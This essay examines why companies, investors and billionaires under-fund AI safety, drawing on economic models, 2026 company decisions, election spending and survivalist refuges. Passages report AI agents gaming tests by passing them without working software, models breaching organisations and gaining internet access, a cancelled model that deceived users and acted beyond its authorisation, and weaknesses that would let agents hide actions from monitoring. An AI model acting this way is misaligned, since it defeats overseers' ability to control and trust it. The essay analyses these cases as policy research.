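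Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the part that customers can't see to grow. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of having an AI do a task, while checking the result takes human time. Early AI products were mostly chat, images and short code, which a person can check in seconds. With longer tasks, a firm may do best to use unchecked AI work, because it keeps the profit and shares the risk of hidden errors with everyone else. Checking with another AI can create false confidence, since both may miss the same mistakes.

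Catalini and colleagues also argue that once AI output is cheap, a firm that can vouch for its output will have an advantage that rivals will struggle to copy. That would give firms a reason to pay for checks that buyers want, but probably not for checks that mainly protect third parties. To encourage the latter, Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for the rare disasters they cause.

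The prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026 gave investors a commercial reason to care about safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand, business and financial results. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus to cover them. But a prospectus is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, so its emphasis is weak evidence about what Anthropic's owners care about.

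### When customers keep part of the benefit

Companies can underfund even the safety that their customers want. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over a fee. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for travellers.

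Competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The supplier may spend too little on training, because although the training helps every agency, the supplier earns money from it only through higher fees, and each agency bargains to keep part of the gain. The agencies would gain as a group by paying for more training, but they can't arrange this because they negotiate separately.

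Let $\phi$ be the supplier's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and suppose that $n$ of the supplier's training examples do as much good as $n^{\tau}$ of an agency's own, with $\tau$ below 1. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and also do some training themselves, the model implies that

$$\frac{\text{supplier's training}}{\text{training that maximises industry profit}} = \phi^{\,1/(1-\tau)}.$$

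When both numbers are 0.5, so that 10,000 of the supplier's examples are worth 100 of an agency's, the supplier does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, and less if it charges by use.

Tsoy considers lesser failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. When the supplier reduces these failures, it can charge its customers for part of the benefit. If its training also made an AI takeover less likely, most of that benefit would go to people it never negotiates with.

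### When AI agents divert capacity from their owners

An owner also has a direct financial reason to want aligned AI, because a misaligned agent wastes the owner's computing power. Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether this is enough to make markets control the problem. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, imagines many identical firms that each own AI capacity $A$. An agent at each firm diverts an amount $b$ to something the owner never authorised, such as passing performance tests without delivering working software. It chooses $b$ to maximise

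$$m\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\left(1+\frac{b}{b_0}\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and $m$ is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for possible disasters. The second term is the agent's test score. The agent cares more about this score when $\psi$ is larger, and $b_0$ determines how quickly the benefit of further diversion shrinks. The owner knows what the agent wants but can't control how it uses the capacity.

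Prices limit how much agents divert. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. The remaining useful AI then becomes more valuable, both because it is scarce and because the workers it needs are cheaper. Since each agent also cares about profit, it diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. If all agents together divert $X$, an event destroys part of everyone's output with probability $1-e^{-\xi X}$. For example, one firm's agent could attack systems that other firms use. A larger $\xi$ makes this risk more sensitive to diversion. The event would reduce profits but not test scores, so a higher risk gives each agent less reason to do useful work. If it reduced both in the same proportion, this effect would disappear. With one illustrative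 set of numbers, the agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on how much they expect other agents to divert.

Owners decide beforehand how much capacity to buy. Each allows for its own agent's diversion and its own exposure to a common loss, but treats wages and the chance of the loss as fixed, because one firm hardly affects them. When all firms buy more, wages rise, agents divert more and the loss becomes more likely. Firms together therefore install too much AI, as long as the feedback from risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's illustration, people would be best off with 14% less. Each owner free rides by buying more servers and leaving part of the risk to others.

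The model fits the thousands of businesses that use AI better than it fits the few companies that build the most advanced systems. OpenAI is large enough to affect the shared risk, so it has no reason to treat that risk as fixed, but if it were selfish it would consider only the harm to itself.

A second version of the model, with two industries, can reverse the result. Suppose consumers need both software and devices, and software agents divert 61% of their capacity while device agents divert 0.25%. If device makers buy more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive. The higher price draws software agents back to useful work, and total diversion falls. Device makers ignore this benefit, so they buy too little AI. In this case, a small charge on AI capacity helps people if it applies to software alone or equally to both industries, but hurts them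 if it applies only to devices.

Pinter tests this reversal with 27 combinations of how much the agents care about their test scores, and more AI for device makers raises welfare in 25 of them. It reduces total diversion in only 14 of those 25, so in the other 11 the gain in production outweighs the extra risk. The reversal disappears when one good can easily replace the other.

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. More verification doesn't always help if firms keep the same amount of AI. When every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. Without a common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification. But in the one-industry model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps. Better control makes up for the lost capacity,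 so production hardly changes at first, while diversion and the chance of a common loss fall.

This is the most useful of Pinter's results for someone who wants AI companies to pay for safety, because the companies could act on it by spending differently rather than spending more. Four technology companies plan to invest $733 billion in 2026. One percent of that would be about $7.3 billion, probably more than the world spends on AI safety in a year.

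How much this matters depends on numbers nobody has measured. Pinter asked four language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for plausible values for 10,000 software firms over one year, and collected three answers from each. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is 0.1–1.3%, and that the feedback from risk adds very little. In two of the models' 36 scenarios, the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and language models' guesses about how often AI agents misbehave give little reason for comfort. In the central answers, people keep 80–90% of their income after a loss, so these disasters are much milder than an AI takeover.

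### Founders, investors, staff and owners of everything

So far we have considered only an owner's interest in raising the company's value. Owners also have other property and their own lives to protect, which changes how much they should want the company to spend on safety.

A person who owns a fraction $\alpha$ of a company pays only that fraction of its safety bill. If they value their own life at $v$, fear of death alone gives them a reason to support any spending up to

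$$\frac{\Delta v}{\alpha}.$$

The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that the company is worth $1 trillion. As in the earlier estimates, it also assumes that people value their lives at about 116 times their annual income and that fortunes yield 4% a year. The last owner holds the same fraction of every company in a world stock market worth $100 trillion.

| Owner | Stake in the company | Other wealth or income | Most the company should spend to remove one basis point |
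|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $20 billion | None | $465 million |
| Employee | $5 million | $400,000 salary | $1.4 billion |
| Venture investor | $200 million | $800 million | $2.3 billion |
| Holder of the whole market | $200 million | $19.8 billion | $46.5 billion |

Someone with most of their wealth outside the company should want it to spend more, because they have much to lose in a catastrophe and pay little of the cost. Even the founder should want the company to spend far more than the $9.3 million they would pay as a private donor. Other shareholders pay 98% of the cost, so controlling the company raises the founder's limit fiftyfold. A founder who thought a basis point cost $100 million would have a selfish reason to make the company buy it.

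Influence over the company follows roughly the reverse order. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to keep the company to its mission. The trust would take charge if enough founders left, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Much therefore depends on what the founders want. A founder who mainly wants to build the most powerful AI first would lose more from a delay than the table shows.

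Venture investors hold stakes in many young companies and expect most to fail, so they look for the few that could grow enormously. Their funds have to sell their stakes within a limited time, often about ten years, and the managers usually keep a share of the profits without having to cover the losses. These incentives favour risky investments over safety work that brings returns late or only by preventing harm.

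Employees know more about the danger than most shareholders and can threaten to leave. But much of their pay is in shares, which can lose value if a release is delayed. This conflict of interest is especially awkward for the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Companies could pay them in cash instead, which would cost little and remove one reason to approve a risky model.

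An investor with shares across the whole market also owns part of the banks, hospitals and insurers that a disaster would damage. If one AI company slows down and loses customers to another, this investor loses much less than the company's founder, because the investor owns shares in both companies. But most such investors hold their shares through index funds and have no direct say in how a company trains its models. They would also gain if faster AI progress raised profits everywhere, so they may not want a slowdown.

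### Limited liability and racing

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested and no more, even if their company causes far greater damage. Suppose that a company worth $E$ can release a model that adds $G$ to its value if all goes well. With probability $p$, the model instead causes damage $D$, which is larger than $E$. If courts take everything the company has, its shareholders still gain on average from a release when

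$$(1-p)\,G > p\,E, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{G}{G+E}.$$

If society also gains $G$, the release is worthwhile for society only when $p$ is below $G/(G+D)$. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, the gain is $50 billion and the damage would be $10 trillion. The shareholders would accept a risk of up to 4.8%, while society should accept at most 0.5%. The shareholders of a start-up worth $1 billion would accept up to 98% for the same gain, because they can lose only $1 billion.

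Limited liability weakens owners' motive to prevent expensive disasters much more than their motive to prevent ones that could kill them, because it limits what they pay but can't protect their lives.

Competition can give even owners who fear for their lives a reason not to pause. Suppose two companies, one careful and one careless, are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerous system. The system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful company builds it and a 10% chance if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 7.5%. If the careful company pauses, the careless one finishes first and the risk rises to 10%. The careful company's owners are then safer if it keeps going, unless it has enough of a lead to pause and still finish first.

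This reasoning is valid, but it is convenient for owners, because every company can believe it is the careful one. A pause that bound both companies would avoid the problem, and neither would lose customers to the other.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what one would expect from the racing example. Dropping the pledge did the owners no obvious harm and spared them from having to stop alone.

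Anthropic kept to this position in its October prospectus. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

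OpenAI and Anthropic did each stop some work without waiting for their rivals after their AI systems broke into other organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

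OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company stopped training its most capable models, blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days.

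Neither company seems to have published what its pauses cost, but Anthropic's contracts give some idea of the possible scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity arrives in December. Leaving that capacity idle for 11 days would waste about $1.1 billion, although a company that stops training can use many of the same chips to serve customers.

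A long halt in sales would be much harder to afford. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, less than the full monthly cost of the SpaceXAI contract. It had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, but also roughly $800 billion of computing commitments. It could easily afford a pause of a few weeks, but these commitments give its owners a strong reason to keep the company growing.

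In late September OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. These faults could be dangerous in a more powerful system, but they would also annoy paying customers. Owners who fear a catastrophe and owners who only want to protect their sales would therefore both be expected to cancel the release.

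The training pauses are somewhat better evidence of concern about shared risk, because customers never see most of what happens in training. But attacks on outsiders also bring lawsuits and investigations, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. All the pauses with a known length were short, and none required the owners to stop competing.

Investors' reactions are hard to judge because neither company had publicly traded shares during these events. In September, the Reuters report *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* gave a figure about 12% higher than the $1.25 trillion that Bloomberg reported in November. By then OpenAI had also postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Safety problems may have contributed to the lower valuation or the delay, but neither report shows that they did. Even the lower figure was well above OpenAI's $852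 billion valuation in March. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value would probably exceed $1 trillion, despite more than 90 pages of warnings, so investors don't seem to have demanded much more safety in return for their money.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update and days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI advertised the model as following users' directions more closely and beating Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. In October, METR and Redwood had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't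 verified the fixes. A customer choosing between the two companies' models has little reason to pay extra for that verification.

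## How the wealthy could gain from AI that obeys them

AI companies profit most from safety work that makes their systems do what the company or its customers want. Rich people who fear AI takeover should want such work too, and it could make them richer. But an owner can use an obedient AI to replace workers, influence elections or outmanoeuvre rivals, so fear of misaligned AI gives rich people no reason to share power or income more widely.

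### Obedience to the operator and benefit to everyone

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish *direct alignment*, their term for operator alignment, from *social alignment*, in which an AI pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and doesn't care, the system has done what he wanted and only social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases. Better engineering could help in the first, but in the second someone else would have to make Mark change course.

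Society's goals are hard to define because no voting rule can always turn people's conflicting preferences into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore call an AI socially aligned if it doesn't contradict choices on which people broadly agree. They suggest that nearly everyone wants to avoid human extinction, and perhaps that nearly everyone would object to AI that replaced all workers without leaving people enough to live on. This is a rather weak standard, since an economy that kept everyone fed and gave the rest of its income to ten families might meet it.

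A perfectly altruistic operator would aim for social alignment without outside pressure. Korinek and Balwit expect that other operators will need pressure from taxes, bans, rights to sue, impact assessments and social norms, since the developer's main aim is direct alignment and social alignment "may be an afterthought".

Suppose an AI would produce income $W$ if it obeyed its owner, that this happens with probability $q$, and that the owner keeps a share $s$. The owner's expected income is

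$$q\,s\,W.$$

The owner gains from research that raises $q$, the chance that the AI obeys, but loses from any rule that lowers $s$, their share of the income, without raising $q$. Cutting the owner's share from 90% to 60% would leave them worse off unless it also raised the chance of obedience from 60% to 90%. An owner who expects misaligned AI to kill them would give up much more than this for a higher $q$. But sharing the income doesn't obviously make an AI easier to control, so even a frightened owner has little reason to share it.

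### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe what could happen to everyone else if AI replaced nearly all workers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools and fair courts because these help people earn more. Software companies that need scarce engineers offer high salaries and free meals.

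In their account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, because AI does the work more cheaply, and then replace more senior people as it improves. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and from firms that use or supply them. Educating a child then brings governments little extra tax revenue. Parents may still want human teachers, but they would have no wages to pay them with, and governments would have no financial reason to fund schools.

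Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that can sell oil or minerals has less reason to develop a population it can tax. AI could make this worse by replacing the people an oil state still needs to run its ministries and army.

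Norway is a counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, and the country has remained a democracy. Drago and Laine cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, although Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and needs its workers for most of the rest.

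Fear of revolt can also lead a ruler to spend more on the population. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much the rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because the government could detect most plots early and put down an uprising with drones.

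Drago and Laine expect anyone with substantial capital when the intelligence curse arrives to have a permanent advantage. A selfish owner who agrees has no reason to prevent it and good reason to acquire more capital first. But Drago and Laine also expect café chains to lose their customers while landlords and energy companies thrive, so a billionaire with a retail empire could lose a fortune even if every AI system were obedient.

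The comparison with oil states should also worry rich people who have no influence over the government. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small entourage monopolises the oil money. A government that lived on AI revenue and had machines to defend it might have little need for most of today's billionaires or their employees.

### When a coup no longer needs soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Today, anyone who attempts this needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people.

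Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's leaders, that someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others deploy, and that a few people could have sole access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems.

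Better operator alignment could make such a coup easier, because plotters need AI systems that do what they want. A donor who pays for research on control therefore lowers the risk of AI takeover but may raise the risk that a person takes over instead. Plotters would also have to give AI systems weapons and authority while keeping most humans from interfering, which would be a very good opportunity for a misaligned system to take power for itself. So checks against coups should make AI takeover somewhat less likely too.

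### Why most billionaires might want checks

Obedient AI is most attractive to people who expect it to obey them. Only a few of the world's more than 3,400 billionaires control a company that builds the strongest AI systems or could expect a place in a group that used those systems to seize power.

Suppose someone with $1 billion keeps it if there are effective checks on concentrated power. Without checks, each member of the controlling group ends up with $1 trillion and every other billionaire with $1 million. A billionaire with log utility, who gains the same amount of well-being from each doubling of wealth, should want checks unless their chance of joining the group is above 50%. One who values every dollar equally should want checks only if that chance is below about 0.1%. If the group chose 20 billionaires at random, each would have a chance of about 0.6%, so a billionaire with log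 utility would support checks, while one who values every dollar equally would gamble on joining the group.

In reality, the chances of gaining control are very unequal, and the people with the best chances also have the most influence over AI. For the rest of the wealthy, I think the case for checks is strong. Even a retail billionaire who values every dollar equally would be foolish to think their chance of controlling OpenAI was as good as in a random draw.

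This argument from self-interest supports limiting power better than it supports sharing it widely. Billionaires could feel safe under rules that divided control among a few hundred owners and did nothing for anybody else. Each billionaire would also be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others.

### Which safety measures each group would want

The table gives my best guess about three people who care only about themselves and their own money. The wealthy outsider has no AI investments, and the person without capital lives on wages.

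| Measure | Owner of an AI company | Wealthy outsider | Person without capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable obedience | Yes. It improves the product and keeps the owner in control. | Mostly. It prevents AI takeover but strengthens whoever owns the AI. | Partly. It prevents AI takeover but may speed up the loss of jobs. |
| Security against theft | Yes. The AI is the company's most valuable property. | Yes. A thief could be a criminal gang or a hostile state. | Mostly. It stops dangerous theft but also keeps AI in a few hands. |
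| Outside audits | Only if customers value them or rivals face them too. | Yes. Someone else pays, and auditors may find hidden loyalties. | Yes, for the same reasons. |
| Liability for harm | No, unless it hurts rivals more. | Yes, because courts could make the company pay for damaged property. | Yes, although suing is expensive. |
| Slower development | Only if every rival slows down too. | Depends on age and health. | Probably. It means more years of wages but later medical advances. |
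| Limits on concentrated power | No, if the owner expects to hold that power. | Yes. The outsider would probably be on the losing side. | Yes, and wider limits than the outsider needs. |
| Redistribution | No, beyond what keeps customers and public order. | No, for the same reason. | Yes. It may be the only income left after wages fall. |

Owners of AI companies and people without capital both want protection from AI takeover, so appeals to a common danger are plausible. They disagree most about redistribution and limits on power. Wealthy people who don't own AI companies are natural allies of people without capital on audits, liability and limits on concentrated power, but not on taxes.

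Drago and Laine want to harden the world against AI catastrophes partly because fear of such catastrophes encourages calls to centralise control of AI. If societies were better at resisting attacks, they would have less reason to put the strongest systems under a few people's control. Better security could therefore protect the wealthy from misuse of AI and still weaken their power.

The public seems more willing to slow AI development than an AI company's owner would be. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The poll included people with savings and shares, so it only roughly represents the views of people without capital.

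Most wealthy people have some stake in the AI industry, because anyone who invests in the whole stock market owns part of it. Suppose 20% of an investor's fortune is in AI companies, and a weak AI law raises the value of those holdings by 10%. The investor still loses money overall if the law lowers the value of everything else they own by more than 2.5%. Such a person could reasonably support strict rules, but would have to notice the harm to the other 80% while their AI shares were rising.

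### Who paid for politics in 2026

Donors spent large sums on the American elections of November 2026 to influence the rules on AI, which is some evidence of what AI owners want. They gave much of it through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million that year, while its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. If all of this money went to the main committee that year,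 these four people supplied almost everything it reported. The network also has a nonprofit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors, so the filings are an incomplete record of the network's funding.

Leading the Future asked for one national set of AI rules in place of separate state laws. In Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, the group's strategist Zac Moffatt praised "pro-innovation candidates" who want a national framework. A national law could be strict, but Leading the Future wanted light regulation. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

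On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that its Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that supporters of stricter rules also wanted states to keep the right to make their own AI rules. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost.

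| | Leading the Future | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025 | $80 million (Public First Action) |
| Primaries, from filings to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election, from filings to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
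| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 (Public First) |

The October amounts come from CNBC's count of election filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They add up to $73 million, although CNBC put the total at about $78.5 million. The later totals, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, probably also cover other kinds of spending, so the difference between the October and later totals doesn't measure a late surge.

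The most expensive contest between the two sides was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, and groups on Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores, a state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, which Weigel (2025) describes in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* as requiring new AI safety standards. He lost 35% to 39%.

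Leading the Future's high success rate can mislead, because most of its money went to candidates who were already likely to win, while most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED finding relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Supporting a likely winner can still buy goodwill, and the threat of opposition spending may affect legislators who are never targeted.

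### What the money says about beliefs

A donor to Leading the Future doesn't necessarily dismiss AI takeover. They may think that state laws would do nothing to prevent it, or that a careful American company must win the race. They may also expect the AI to obey them. Donors to Public First may likewise have motives other than fear of a takeover. Anthropic, which gave $40 million, presents itself as a careful company, and rules that bound every developer would cost it less than acting carefully alone. The donation was also small for the company, at about 11 hours of its average revenue in the first half of 2026.

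Higher share prices alone could justify the industry's donations. An investor with $5 billion in AI companies breaks even on a $12.5 million gift if it raises the expected value of those shares by 0.25%. If the same investor gave only to avoid dying, and valued their life at 4.65 times their fortune as in the earlier estimates, the gift would have to lower their risk of death by about 5.4 basis points. Even at $10 million a basis point, the lowest price considered earlier, $12.5 million would buy less than a quarter of that reduction. A political gift might reduce the risk further by changing the law, but it would have to achieve much less to be worthwhile for an investor who wants higher share prices.

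The gifts also show that free riding doesn't always stop the rich from paying for something that benefits others. All AI investors, including those who gave nothing, gain from favourable rules, yet a few donors gave millions. This fits Olson's theory, since investors with very large stakes may gain enough to make paying alone worthwhile.

Donors' other political spending is harder to interpret. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) put Andreessen and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans' at $50 million. Some of this money may have had nothing to do with AI. Elon Musk, who has put a substantial probability on AI catastrophe, spent more than $445 million on the election by NDTV Profit's count, several times as much as either AI network. That total doesn't separate spending on AI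 policy from spending on taxes, immigration or helping his party, so we can't tell from it how much he would pay to make AI safer.

In September, Greg Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. He might have changed his mind about regulation, or decided that the network was becoming a liability as voters turned against the industry. The withdrawal alone doesn't show which, and he could have done either without changing his view of how dangerous AI is.

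## Whether wealth can buy a way out

A rich person can buy private protection from AI risk, such as a refuge or a financial hedge. Unlike political donations, which aim to change the rules for everyone, this does not lower the risk for others. It is a tempting alternative to funding AI safety because the buyer keeps the whole benefit, so there is no free-rider problem.

### How a refuge changes the stake

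Suppose that a person values avoiding a catastrophe at $V$ and expects a refuge to save them with probability $h$. Preventing the catastrophe then makes a difference to them only when the refuge would have failed, so it is worth

$$(1-h)\,V.$$

If wealthy people expect a refuge to work half the time, preventing the catastrophe is worth half as much to them. The owner of $1 billion in the earlier estimates would pay $232,500 to lower the risk by one basis point, instead of $465,000. This assumes that life after the catastrophe is as good as life before it. If it were a fifth as good, the same refuge would reduce the amount the owner would pay by only a tenth.

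Someone who wrongly trusts a bunker has as little reason to pay for prevention as someone whose bunker works, because the motive depends on what the owner believes. The owner discovers the mistake only when it is too late to prevent the disaster.

But people can sensibly buy refuges that they hardly trust. For someone with $1 billion, a $3 million refuge is worth its price if it lowers their own risk of death by about 6.5 basis points (0.065%). If they put the chance of a lethal catastrophe at 10%, the refuge needs only a 0.65% chance of saving them. If it takes $100 million of AI safety funding to lower the risk by one basis point, giving the same $3 million to AI safety would lower it by 0.03 basis points, which is worth about $14,000 to them.

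So a selfish billionaire might buy the refuge, give nothing to AI safety, and still have more than 99% of their original stake in preventing the catastrophe. Free riding would explain the lack of a donation better than the refuge does. An opinion piece in Silicon Canals argues that an escape plan lets AI leaders take bigger risks with everyone else because it limits their own losses. This is true only to the extent that they expect the plan to work.

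### How many rich people have one

The figure people usually quote comes from journalist Evan Osnos's 2017 New Yorker article on wealthy survivalists. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told Osnos that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", according to domain-b's *Silicon Valley elite preparing for apocalypse* (2017). The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* restates this as about half of the super-wealthy, a much larger group.

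Hoffman's estimate was a guess based on a loose definition. According to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026), it covered everything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet property in another country, and he compared the decision to buying a holiday home. Many billionaires would own a house abroad even if they expected no disaster.

Osnos's interviews are better evidence of what these people feared. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, he said that Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had eye surgery partly so that he wouldn't need glasses or contact lenses if society broke down. Others worried that workers who lost their jobs to AI would turn on the people who built it. They were mostly preparing for angry humans and a weak government, which is a different problem from an AI system seizing power.

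More recent reports suggest that AI has become a bigger part of the fear. According to Vesti.bg's *ИИ, войни и масови безредици*, bunker sellers told Newsweek in 2026 that clients now bring up AI more often, although one said that a client often mentions three or four dangers in the same conversation. Sellers also have an interest in saying that demand is growing. The BBC repeats a report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human intelligence). Mark Zuckerberg denies that the roughly 5,000-square-foot underground space at his Hawaiian estate is a doomsday bunker, and calls it a little shelter.

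Billionaires can easily afford a refuge. Osnos visited a converted missile silo in Kansas where an apartment cost about $3 million and there were enough supplies for 75 people. Exame reports that the Czech company Oppidum sells bunkers from €7.5 million, and that the American company SAFE plans a $300 million underground club for 625 members, or $480,000 per member. These examples don't show how many billionaires have bought a refuge because of AI, or how much they trust those refuges.

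### Where a refuge would help

Unrest is the danger Osnos's survivalists had most clearly in mind. They expected it to build gradually, which would give them time to leave, and a remote house would probably help if the trouble were local or short. The weak point of this plan is the staff. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) describes Rushkoff's meeting with five very rich men, at least two of them billionaires, who spent most of an hour asking how to keep control of their guards after a collapse. One had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound, but didn't know how he would pay them once money was worthless. The men considered secret locks on the food supply, disciplinary collars and robot guards.

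Rushkoff doesn't name the men, so nobody can check the story, but the problem is real. A former bodyguard told the BBC that his team's first step in a real disaster would be to get rid of their billionaire employer and take the bunker. Obedient robots would solve this, but misaligned ones would endanger an owner shut in with them, so bunker owners have one more reason to want operator alignment.

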